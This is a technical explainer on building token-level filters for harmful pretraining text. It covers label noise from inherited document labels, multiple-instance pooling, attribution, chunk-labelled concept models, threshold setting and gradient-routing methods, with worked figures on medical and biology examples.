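Many inherited labels are wrong. In the earlier sample of a thousand documents, half of the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical but would inherit a medical label. A classifier trained on these labels can still become more accurate than the labels themselves, because the errors partly cancel out. Words about harbours appear in both flagged and unflagged documents, while words about dosage appear mostly in flagged ones.

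### What a classifier learns from inherited labels

Let x stand for everything the classifier can use to judge a token, such as the word and its neighbours, and let q(x) be the true probability that such a token is harmful. Let a be the chance that a harmful token lies in a flagged document, and b the same chance for a clean token. If a is the same for all harmful tokens and b is the same for all clean ones, the probability that a token with features x inherits a harmful label is

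a·q(x) + b·(1 − q(x)) = b + (a − b)·q(x).

With enough training data, the classifier learns this probability instead of q(x). As long as a is greater than b, this probability rises with q(x), so the classifier still ranks tokens correctly from least to most likely to be harmful, though its scores are on a different scale.

In the sample, the flagged documents contain 90,000 of the 122,800 medical tokens and 90,000 of the 877,200 clean ones, so a is about 0.73 and b is about 0.10.

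| True probability that the token is medical | Score learned from inherited labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |

A developer who kept the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag only tokens that are at least 63% likely to be medical. If the document labels covered less than half of the medical tokens, no token could score above 0.5, and the classifier would flag nothing even if it ranked the tokens perfectly.

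Statisticians call this pattern class-conditional label noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) defines it by two error rates, the share of positives labelled negative and the share of negatives labelled positive. Here the first rate is 1 − a, or 27%, and the second is b, or 10%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a formula of the same form for two classes.

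The result about ranking is also well established. According to *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022), the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies the idea to particle physics and describes finding that threshold as the only remaining difficulty. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the threshold stays at 0.5 if the two error rates are equal and below one half. Inherited labels will seldom have equal rates, because one rate depends on how much harmful text the document labels miss and the other on how much clean text the flagged documents contain.

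Sampling shifts the scores again. Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of tokens from flagged and unflagged documents, although flagged documents contain only 18% of the tokens in the sample. A token that is 50% likely to be medical then scores about 0.77 instead of 0.42, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every token at least 12% likely to be medical. The order of the tokens still doesn't change.

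Inherited labels also require more training data. The scores now span a range of only 0.63, so random errors in them matter more. Estimating q(x) near one half as accurately as with true labels takes about 2.5 times as many tokens, and probably more, because all the tokens in a document share one label and its error.

### When the ranking fails

The derivation assumes that the document label depends on a token's features only through whether the token is harmful. In practice, some kinds of clean text are much more common in flagged documents than others. The chances a and b then vary with x, and the learned score becomes

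b(x) + (a(x) − b(x))·q(x).

This no longer has to rise with q(x). *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives the general version for any number of classes and shows that the damage depends on which examples have the wrong labels as well as on how many do. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the same kind of noise. Some invented figures show how it could affect a medical filter:

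| Text | Medical? | Share of such text in flagged documents | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for taking a heart drug | yes | 95% | 0.95 |
| Reference list | no | 60% | 0.60 |
| Seasickness advice | yes | 15% | 0.15 |
| Ferry times | no | 2% | 0.02 |

The reference list scores higher than the seasickness advice, so any threshold low enough to remove the advice also removes the references. A site header that appeared only in flagged documents would score 1, higher than the heart drug. House style can also mislead the classifier, for example if most of the flagged documents are papers from journals that use fixed headings in their abstracts.

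The low score for seasickness advice may be the more serious error. Such advice mostly appears in travel articles and similar documents, which a document labeller correctly labels as non-medical. A token filter is supposed to catch exactly this kind of scattered text.

A classifier that reads a lot of context is especially likely to break the assumption. If it reads the whole document, it can detect that the document is medical and give every token the same high score, which would be nearly perfect when measured against inherited labels. Limiting it to a few words on each side of a token would prevent this, but then it might not distinguish a medical "virus" from a computer one. Rathi and Radford train a simple classifier on fixed hidden states, which makes such shortcuts harder to learn, but still possible if the hidden states already represent the document's subject.

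### Testing for shortcuts

The most useful test compares tokens within a document. The developer marks the harmful spans in about a hundred flagged documents, then measures how often a harmful token scores higher than a clean token from the same document. If the result is near 100%, the classifier can locate the harmful spans, but if it is near 50%, the classifier can only identify harmful documents.

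A test that pools tokens from the whole corpus can hide this failure. Suppose a classifier simply gives every token its document's label. If ties count as half, a random medical token beats a random clean one with probability

(1 + a − b) / 2,

which is about 82% in the sample. That looks like a useful token classifier, but within any one document it does no better than chance.

To find out which shortcut the classifier has learned, the developer can list the highest-scoring tokens that a reader considers clean and look for citations, site names and menu text among them. Pasting a suspect header onto clean pages is a more direct check, since it shouldn't raise their scores. Training on some websites and testing on others also helps, because the classifier can't use one site's header to label pages from another.

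The remedy depends on the shortcut. Headers and reference lists are easy to strip before training. House style is harder to remove, but the developer can add clean documents in the same style, such as physics papers with similar headings, so that the style no longer predicts the label. Neither remedy helps with the seasickness advice, which requires labels on smaller units, or at least document labels that record whether a document contains any medical advice.

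### Document, sentence and token labels compared

Rathi and Radford tested inherited labels on medicine. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label the documents from their token classifier's training set, either as whole documents or sentence by sentence, and each token inherited the label of its document or sentence. They trained token classifiers on these labels, using the hidden states of the smallest forward and backward pair, and compared them with one trained on the token labels from the autoencoder.

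The classifiers trained on coarser labels agreed only slightly less well with the autoencoder's labels. Rathi and Radford also filtered the pretraining corpus with each classifier and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. The coarser labels again gave slightly worse results, but the filters still worked.

The first comparison is biased in favour of token labels, because the classifier trained on the autoencoder's labels could also learn the autoencoder's mistakes, which would be scored as correct. The real difference in accuracy may therefore be even smaller. The filtering test is better evidence, although the authors had cleaned its medical and biology texts with the same labelling method.

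The test results also provide some indirect evidence against shortcuts. The academic and book collections in the training set include PubMed and medRxiv, where nearly every document is medical, and Project Gutenberg, where hardly any are. A classifier could have learned to tell these collections apart by style. That would have helped little on the educational web pages of the test set, so the good results suggest that the classifiers had mostly learned something about medicine. But the test pooled tokens from many documents, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers separated medical from clean text within a page.

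More worryingly, filters based on coarser labels fell further behind as the models grew. This may be because larger models learn more from the harmful text that a filter misses. If the trend continues, a difference that hardly matters at 521 million parameters could become important in a model a hundred times as large, but nobody appears to have tested this.

In a related experiment, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on a pair of models with 13 million parameters, used them to label new text, and trained stronger classifiers on those labels. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak one, while the stronger document classifier did consistently worse than its weak counterpart. This suggests that token classifiers can recover from systematic labelling errors, and inherited labels have many of these. However, the experiment didn't test inherited labels, because each weak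 classifier had learned from labels for its own unit.

Medicine is a favourable case because its vocabulary is distinctive. In a paper flagged for hazardous biology, the harmless text may use nearly the same vocabulary as the dangerous passage. A classifier trained on inherited labels would then have trouble separating the two, even if headers and reference lists were removed.

### Multiple-instance learning

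When spans inherit their document's label, every token in a flagged document is labelled harmful. Multiple-instance learning assumes only that a flagged document has at least one harmful span and an unflagged document has none. Researchers in this field call the document a bag and its spans instances.

The model gives each span a score pᵢ, and a pooling function combines the n scores into a document score ŷ. Training compares only ŷ with the document label, but afterwards the developer can use the pᵢ to label the spans. Three common pooling functions are

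mean: ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

maximum: ŷ = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

noisy-OR: ŷ = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

The last is the probability that at least one span is harmful if the spans are independent.

Suppose the ferry article has a "contains medical advice" label. Early in training, the model scores the sentence about the tablet 0.9, the one about sipping water 0.6, and each of the other four 0.05.

| Pooling | Document score | Loss | Which scores training raises |
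|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 1.26 | all six equally |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.11 | only the tablet sentence |
| Noisy-OR | 0.97 | 0.03 | mostly the tablet sentence |

If we average the sentence scores, the loss reaches zero only when all six are 1, so training repeats the mistake of inherited labels. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) rejects the mean for combining span scores in this kind of task.

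Using the maximum avoids applying the document's label to the four clean sentences, but the model also learns nothing from the second medical sentence. It can learn about that sentence only from other documents in which similar advice has the highest score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), on finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, warns that giving all the credit to one span can make training unstable and generalisation poor.

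Attention pooling lets the model learn how much weight each span deserves. If zᵢ is the list of numbers that represents span i, the weights and the document score are

wᵢ = exp(ω(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ω(zⱼ)), ŷ = ψ(Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ),

where ω is a small network that rates the importance of a span and ψ is a classifier. The weights are not probabilities of harm. They add up to 1 in every document, so ten equally harmful spans get 0.1 each, and the spans of a perfectly clean document also share a total of 1. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* treats the weights only as a proxy for span scores. Nothing in the formula forces the weight onto harmful spans either, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* notes that the model can settle on degenerate solutions.

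### How well pooling finds the right place

The clearest figures come from sound, where the timing of an event is easier to check. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognisers on recordings labelled with which speech sounds occurred, but not when or in what order. On test recordings, the error rate was 40.7% with maximum pooling and 91.5% with noisy-OR, which mostly predicted silence. A standard system that was also given the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%.

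They then trained networks to detect 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds in ten-second clips, again without timings. The two pooling functions did about equally well at identifying which sounds a clip contained, with F1 scores of 50.1% for the maximum and 49.6% for noisy-OR. At locating the sounds, the maximum scored 45.8% and noisy-OR 40.9%, both with thresholds chosen on the test data. With thresholds chosen in advance, as they would be in real use, the maximum scored 39.4%.

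Noisy-OR can fail on text for the same reason it failed on audio. In one recording of 130 short frames, the network gave a speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in every frame. Noisy-OR combined these into a 93% probability that the sound occurred somewhere, which nearly matched the recording's label, so training did little to raise the probability in any one frame. The formula also assumes that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are usually alike, so it penalises a single false alarm once for every frame it covers. Tokens in a sentence are also related to one another. A developer who uses noisy-OR should at least check whether the token scores are implausibly small, since this problem can occur even when document scores are good.

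Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, trained a model only on sentiment labels for whole documents and used attention to score the sentences or shorter, clause-like units within them. The model beat several baselines on a new set of documents with sentiment labels for each unit. People also judged summaries made from the clause-like units more informative than those made from sentences, which is some evidence that document labels can be used to score spans shorter than a sentence.

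One complaint doesn't make a favourable review negative, so a document's sentiment is closer to a weighted average of its parts, which attention is suited to computing. Harm is different because one dangerous passage makes the whole document dangerous, however harmless the rest is.

The definition of the document label matters at least as much as the choice of pooling function. Rathi and Radford's document labels would mark the ferry article as clean. Multiple-instance learning would then treat all its sentences as non-medical, and maximum pooling would lower the score of the tablet sentence. In the thousand-document sample, the same error would affect the documents that hold 32,800 medical tokens.

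For multiple-instance learning, the labeller should therefore flag a document that contains any of the concept. Inherited labels need a stricter rule. In the earlier counts for medicine, about 230 of the thousand documents contain none. If the labeller flagged the other 770, a would rise to 1, but b would rise to about 0.74, because most clean tokens are in documents with some medicine in them. The learned scores would span only 0.26 instead of 0.63, and the classifier would need far more data to rank tokens well. Because the two methods need different document labels, a developer should choose the method before ordering them.

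### Removing and attributing spans

Both of the previous methods train a new model. If the developer already has a good document classifier, another option is to test which spans it responds to. The simplest way is to remove span i and measure how far the document's score falls,

αᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i),

where f(x) is the classifier's score for document x. A document of 25 sentences takes 26 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each sentence. Scoring every token separately would take hundreds.

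Gradient methods score all the tokens together. Integrated Gradients replaces each token's input embedding Tᵢ with a baseline T₀ meaning "nothing here", then moves back to the real embedding in S steps:

φᵢ = (1/S) Σₛ (Tᵢ − T₀) · ∇ᵢf(T⁽ˢ⁾), with T⁽ˢ⁾ = T₀ + (s/S)(T − T₀).

Here T is the embeddings of the whole document, and ∇ᵢf measures how the score responds to a small change in token i's embedding. A token gets a high φᵢ if moving its embedding from the baseline to its real value raises the score.

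*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to methods of this kind. First, a plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the developer wants to know the effect of removing the whole word. Second, if the classifier was never trained on text with gaps, its score for such text is less reliable, and a drop in the score may reflect the gap itself. The paper addresses the second objection by training the model on text with hidden tokens, so that a hidden token becomes a normal input. A developer could do the same with a document classifier by hiding random spans during fine-tuning.

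Removing one span at a time also works poorly when a document repeats the same kind of content. If a first-aid manual has ten chapters, removing any one of them barely lowers the score, so the method marks none of them as medical. It works much better on a travel guide with a single medical passage. Integrated Gradients usually handles repetition better, because it moves all the tokens away from the baseline together and divides the total change in score among them. Another option is to remove everything except one span, but the classifier then scores a much shorter text than it was trained on.

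Even a perfectly accurate attribution shows only what the classifier relied on. If the classifier uses a site header to recognise medical documents, the attribution will correctly point to the header. Attribution is therefore a poor source of labels when the classifier has learned shortcuts, though it is useful for finding those shortcuts.

There is little evidence on whether attribution finds complete harmful spans. FineHarm reports trouble with deletion, and any method that looks for the smallest decisive change could miss most of a harmful span in the same way. Before using attributions to filter a corpus, a developer should compare them with human-marked spans and check recall in particular.

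### Steerling-8B and the Atlas labels

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs used labels on chunks of text to train scores for individual tokens at a much larger scale. They wanted to make a model's outputs easier to explain and control, not to remove harmful text. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has a layer that scores about 33,700 named concepts at every token, and these scores contribute directly to the model's output.

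The labels come from a pipeline called Atlas. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, adding whole sentences until each chunk reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A 24-billion-parameter language model described each chunk with short tags, such as its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, which the team grouped by meaning, filtered and merged into a list of concepts.

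They then trained a smaller labeller, built on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and ran it over a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B's main pretraining run used 1.2 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of two operations per parameter for each token, labelling the corpus took about 2.4% as much computation as training Steerling-8B. A token labeller of the same size would have needed about as much computation to run as the chunk labeller, because both must read all the text. Chunk labels save work mainly in creating the labeller's training data.

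To train token scores from chunk labels, Madsen and colleagues use noisy-OR. If kₜ is the score of one concept at token t, the score for the chunk is

K = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ),

and the loss for a chunk with label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, is

−[y log K + (1 − y) log(1 − K)],

averaged over all the concepts. One high token score is enough to satisfy a positive label. Without a label, every token score has to be low.

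Steerling-8B learns by filling in tokens that are hidden at random during training, and the product covers only the hidden tokens. A chunk can therefore keep its label when none of the tokens that express the concept are hidden. If the share of hidden tokens is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/(m + 1) for a concept expressed by m tokens, or a third of the time when m is 2. In those cases, a high score on some other token lowers the loss. The model can read the visible words around that token, so it may learn to mark the text near a concept more than the text that expresses it.

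Noisy-OR also has the weakness found in work on sound. Suppose the ferry article forms one chunk labelled "motion sickness", and training hides all 60 of its tokens. A score of 0.95 on "tablet" and zero elsewhere gives K = 0.95. A score of 0.05 on every token, including those about the cliffs, gives the same K and therefore the same loss.

Madsen and colleagues evaluated the labeller and the model separately. For the labeller, a language model rated how relevant each predicted concept was to its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant at least minimally present. Predictions on new chunks had an average rating of 2.94, and 95.5% of chunks had an average of at least 2. On matched samples of the tags and concepts, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's. These ratings measure precision by a lenient standard. Nobody rated the concepts that the labeller failed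 to assign, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how much text it missed, and missed text matters more than precision to a developer filtering for harm.

For the model, they used four measures, and all four improved with training compute in a series of smaller models:

| Measure | Steerling-8B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | Whether the chunk scores match the chunk labels |
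| Independence loss | 1.55 | Whether named and unnamed concepts overlap |
| Concept contribution | 87.6% | How much of the output comes from the concept layer |
| Concept alignment | 3.77 out of 5 | Whether each concept favours words that fit its name |

The reported concept loss, rounded to 0.002, is weak evidence that the model identifies the right concepts, because nearly all of the 33,700 concepts are absent from any one chunk. The labeller assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in its own test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The 87.6% also includes a large set of unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels.

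None of the four measures compares token scores with marked tokens. Concept alignment comes closest, since it shows that a concept such as "motion sickness" tends to favour suitable words. But a model could associate the concept with "tablet" and still give the concept a high score throughout the article. The within-document test described above would work just as well on chunks. A few hundred chunks with marked spans would show whether Steerling-8B scores the tablet sentence higher than the one about the cliffs.

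## Setting thresholds when labels are wrong

Every labeller described so far makes mistakes. The threshold, the score above which the developer acts, determines how many of those mistakes waste clean text and how many miss harmful text, but it can't eliminate them.

### A threshold from the two costs

Suppose a token has probability p of being harmful. Let c_waste be the cost of masking a clean token and c_miss the cost of leaving a harmful one in place. Masking the token costs (1 − p)·c_waste on average, and leaving it costs p·c_miss, so masking is the better choice when

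p > c_waste / (c_waste + c_miss).

If a missed token does nine times as much damage as a wasted one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The developer needs to estimate only this ratio, not the damage from each error. A threshold of t implies that a missed token does (1 − t)/t times as much damage as a wasted one. The threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* implies a ratio of about 94, if the classifier's scores are true probabilities.

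The rule also works for larger units if p is the expected share of harmful tokens in the unit. The ferry article is one third medical, so a developer with a threshold of 0.1 should drop it and one with a threshold of 0.5 should keep it. Most document classifiers instead estimate the probability that the document as a whole is about the concept, which can't be used directly in the rule.

A common alternative is the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. Rathi and Radford used it for most of their results because they considered it the fairest balance of precision and recall. In tokens,

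F1 = 2 × (harmful tokens flagged) / (all tokens flagged + all harmful tokens).

If a token has probability p of being a true positive, flagging it adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half of the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. For a classifier with a best F1 of 0.894, the threshold is about 0.45, which is equivalent to counting a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a wasted token. For a classifier with a best F1 of 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 and the ratio is 2.3. The ratio depends on how good the classifier is, not on how dangerous the subject is.

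The cost rule needs scores that are real probabilities in the corpus. A classifier trained on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens, like the one Rathi and Radford built, gives scores that are too high for a corpus in which 12% of tokens are medical. To correct them, the developer multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by 0.12/0.88. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 12%, and the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 0.45. (Inherited labels shift the threshold too, by a different formula.)

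Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 shows why one shouldn't read raw scores as probabilities. Read as a probability, it would mean that they considered wasting clean text 15 times worse than missing text about weapons. They chose it by comparing trained models, so it probably reflects their classifier's scale more than their priorities.

### Comparing units by the tokens they remove

A score of 0.3 can mean very different things for a document and a token. The share of tokens removed is the fairest common scale because it means the same thing for every unit and is also the amount of text the developer has to replace. To set a threshold this way, the developer scores a random sample, sorts its units from highest to lowest score, and places the threshold where the units above it contain the chosen share of tokens. Rathi and Radford used this scale to compare document and token filters in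 their matched test, and to compare their token classifiers with one another.

Comparing filters at a single share of tokens removed can still put one unit at a disadvantage. In the earlier sample of a thousand documents, 12.3% of the tokens were medical and the document filter removed 18%. Even a perfect token filter would have to remove 57,200 clean tokens to match that share. If the share is 5%, no filter can catch more than 41% of the medical tokens. A comparison should therefore cover several shares, and the developer should choose between the filters by the losses of the trained models.

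### How errors weaken a filter

To measure how much bad labels matter, Rathi and Radford made their own labels worse. They took the output of their best token classifier, flipped each label with a fixed probability r, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the error rate after flipping is

e = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The two subtracted terms are the share of labels that were right and weren't flipped, and the share that were wrong and were flipped. With an accuracy of 0.89 and a flip rate of 0.1, the error rate is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or 18.8%.

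Small increases in error weakened filtering sharply when the error rate was low and less when it was high. The compute slowdown roughly followed a power law, so the effect depends on the proportional change in the error rate. Going from 11% to 18.8% multiplies the error by 1.7, while adding the same 7.8 points to an error rate of 40% multiplies it by only 1.2. Improving an already good classifier may therefore be worth more than improving a poor one. The experiment couldn't test error rates below 11%, which was the classifier's own error rate before any labels were flipped.

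In the thousand-document sample, a labeller with 90% precision and recall misses 12,280 medical tokens and wastes as many clean ones. Flipping a tenth of its labels raises the missed tokens to about 22,100 and the wasted ones to about 97,500. Waste grows eightfold because most of the flipped labels are on clean tokens.

These results also complicate the cost rule, which treats every miss as equally harmful. If the first misses do the most damage, c_miss is highest when the filter misses little, so a developer with a good classifier has more reason to set a low threshold than the average c_miss would suggest.

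A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage every time. One that doesn't recognise medical advice in everyday language will miss a whole sentence of it, and similar sentences in other travel articles. A labeller that misses a tenth of medical tokens at random still flags about 18 words of a 20-word sentence of advice, and almost never misses all of it. Both can have a recall of 90%, but only the classifier leaves the model complete instructions to learn from. The experiment therefore probably understates the damage that a real classifier's misses would do at the same error rate.

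### Removing more text

A developer with an unreliable classifier can lower the threshold until it catches nearly all the text it is meant to filter out. Suppose the classifier then flags 99% of the medical tokens and 60% of the clean ones, in a corpus that is 12% medical. Only 0.3% of the remaining tokens are medical, and the model still trains on 40% of the clean ones. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model could learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from what is left.

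They tested this by masking different shares of tokens and training models of up to 521 million parameters. At a given size, masking more tokens made the models worse at everything. But as the models grew, the series with more masking came closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss on other subjects, so increasing model size recovered some of the performance lost by masking useful tokens.

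This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish their broader claim that even a bad classifier can make a good filter. They varied the threshold of their best classifier, which ranks tokens well. If a classifier gave everyday medical advice the same score as ferry timetables, lowering its threshold would remove a lot of clean text before it caught the advice. The recovery also depends on having spare compute and enough clean text left to train on.

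### Training a better classifier on weak labels

Another option is to train a stronger classifier on the bad labels. In the weak-label experiment by Rathi and Radford, this worked for token classifiers but not for document classifiers.

The difference may come from the number of examples. The weak classifiers labelled half of the original training set, which has about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents, so correct labels have many more chances to offset a mistaken one when training a token classifier. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation. On the evidence so far, a developer with poor token labels should try a second round of training, while one with poor document labels would do better to pay for good ones.

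The second round is unlikely to correct a mistake that the weak classifier makes every time, because no correct label contradicts it. The new classifier's scores estimate how often the weak classifier would flag a token, so it also needs a new threshold, set on hand-labelled text.

### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing is a way to limit the damage from harmful text that nobody has labelled. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, trains mainly those parameters on the labelled examples, and deletes the reserved parameters after training. The method works by blocking some of the gradients, which are the adjustments that training computes for each parameter, for some of the text.

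Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and proposed that it could work with incomplete labels because of an effect they call absorption. In their explanation, labelled examples first build up useful features in the reserved parameters. The model then uses those features to predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces its errors on that text, so there is less pressure to learn the same thing in other parameters.

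One demonstration confined learning about a single token, "California", to one number in the model's hidden state. The same number also became associated with related words that hadn't been labelled, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

One experiment tested ways to remove a subject from 28-million-parameter models trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When some of these were unlabelled, gradient routing raised the loss on the unwanted stories more than filtering did, even after the models were retrained on 64 of them. When every story had the right label, filtering was the method most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the models worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

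A larger test labelled only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved parameters initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the biology result. Keyword labels may therefore be more useful for routing than for loss masking.

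Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They divide the training text into three groups:

| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently harmful | all | only the reserved ones |
| Confidently clean | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | all | all |

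Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which also disturbed the adjustments to other parameters. Shilov and colleagues compute all gradients normally and then set the unwanted adjustments to zero. The developer now needs two thresholds, one for text that is very likely harmful and one for text that is very likely clean, and can leave everything in between unlabelled.

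### Results with incomplete labels

In their most controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured leakage, the share of that text that still had an effect after the reserved parameters were removed. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

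Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones. These figures may be too optimistic. Deleting parameters can make Spanish words artificially improbable without removing much knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other loss measurements but not in the leakage figures. Two languages with largely different vocabularies are also easier to separate than medicine and biology.

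The experiments covered many combinations of missed and falsely flagged text. Selective masking removed Spanish better than filtering in almost all of them except those with perfect recall, and its advantage was especially large when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. But it usually had a higher loss on English, and this difference was largest when the labels were good. The method therefore offers a worse trade-off to a developer with an accurate classifier.

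A second experiment used realistic labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, whose articles an existing classifier had labelled by topic. They compared selective masking with a narrow filter that dropped the biology articles and a broad one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. A negative figure means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered model.

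| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

These figures correspond to compute slowdowns on biology of about 20, 25 and 100 times. The filters improved general knowledge because the saved compute was used to train on other articles. Selective masking removed the most biology but damaged neighbouring subjects far more than the narrow filter did. It was also hardly more resistant to fine-tuning. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text with selective masking, the same as with the broad filter, and 85 million with the narrow one.

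All of these labels applied to whole articles. Shilov and colleagues didn't compare their method with a token filter, which could have removed biological passages from medical articles without dropping the rest.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a newer form of gradient routing with a separate removable module for each subject. The results for incomplete labels appear only in the underlying paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. In it, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one experiment they kept the labels on only half of the training data. Every part of the model learned from the unlabelled half, and the filter treated it as clean.

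After Roland and colleagues switched off GRAM's modules, the model did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary model at 85%. GRAM was clearly better, but neither method removed much, since these figures correspond to slowdowns of only 1.7 and 1.2 times. The result also comes from a single model size, as the paper's larger models, of up to 5 billion parameters, had complete labels.

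Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption explains GRAM's advantage but say that nobody has confirmed this directly. Shilov and colleagues have some evidence for it. In their bilingual model, Spanish text adjusted the reserved parameters much more strongly than English text did, even without blocking.

Absorption probably depends on the missed text resembling the labelled text. When researchers remove labels artificially, the resemblance is close. If a classifier overlooks a whole style of writing, the reserved parameters may have learned little that helps predict it, in which case the other parameters will have to learn it. The Wikipedia experiment and the virology test suggest that the method can cope with some systematic gaps, but neither shows how much.

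Routing also complicates the training code and has had little testing at scale. Anthropic calls the GRAM results preliminary and hasn't used the method in its production models. The experiments measured loss, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training to follow instructions would undo the separation. For now, routing is worth trying when a developer can't get recall high enough without too much waste, but a filter is safer when the labels are good.

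### Checks before a full training run

A developer can find many threshold mistakes before paying for the full run, most easily by reading a sample of text that scored close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and the scores are accurate, about 20 of 200 tokens near it should be harmful, and anything from 12 to 28 is compatible with chance. If 60 are harmful, the scores are too low and too few tokens are flagged. The sample should have at most one token from each document, because errors within a document tend to be correlated, and the person checking it needs to see the surrounding text.

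That sample won't include harmful passages with very low scores. To look for those, the developer can plant known passages in ordinary documents and measure what share of the planted tokens the labeller flags. The passages should vary in style, for example a paragraph from a paper, a forum reply and a remark in a travel article. The developer should calculate recall for each style separately, because an average of 90% could mean that the labeller misses a few words everywhere or that it misses every forum reply. If the subject is hazardous, the developer can test styles with passages on a harmless related topic instead. The test can only find weaknesses in the styles the developer included.

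The developer should also train a small model and measure its loss on the nearest retain domain, such as biology for a medical filter, because a general average can hide damage there. In the Wikipedia experiment, the broad filter had the best result on general knowledge and by far the worst on neighbouring subjects. The developer must not clean the test text with the labeller under test.

Training several small models can show whether the threshold is in the right region. The developer removes a different share of tokens for each model, perhaps 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and plots each model's loss on the forget domain against its loss on the nearest retain domain. A model trained on unfiltered data and one trained with random tokens masked are useful controls. At the usual ratio of training text to parameters, the six runs together take less than 1% of the compute of a single 1.8-billion-parameter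 run if each model has 61 million parameters, and about 9% if each has 224 million.

The best threshold can change with scale, so the sweep is worth running at both sizes. In Rathi and Radford's tests, aggressive filters looked better as models grew, while filters based on coarse labels fell further behind. If the two sizes favour different thresholds, the developer should test a third size before committing to either.
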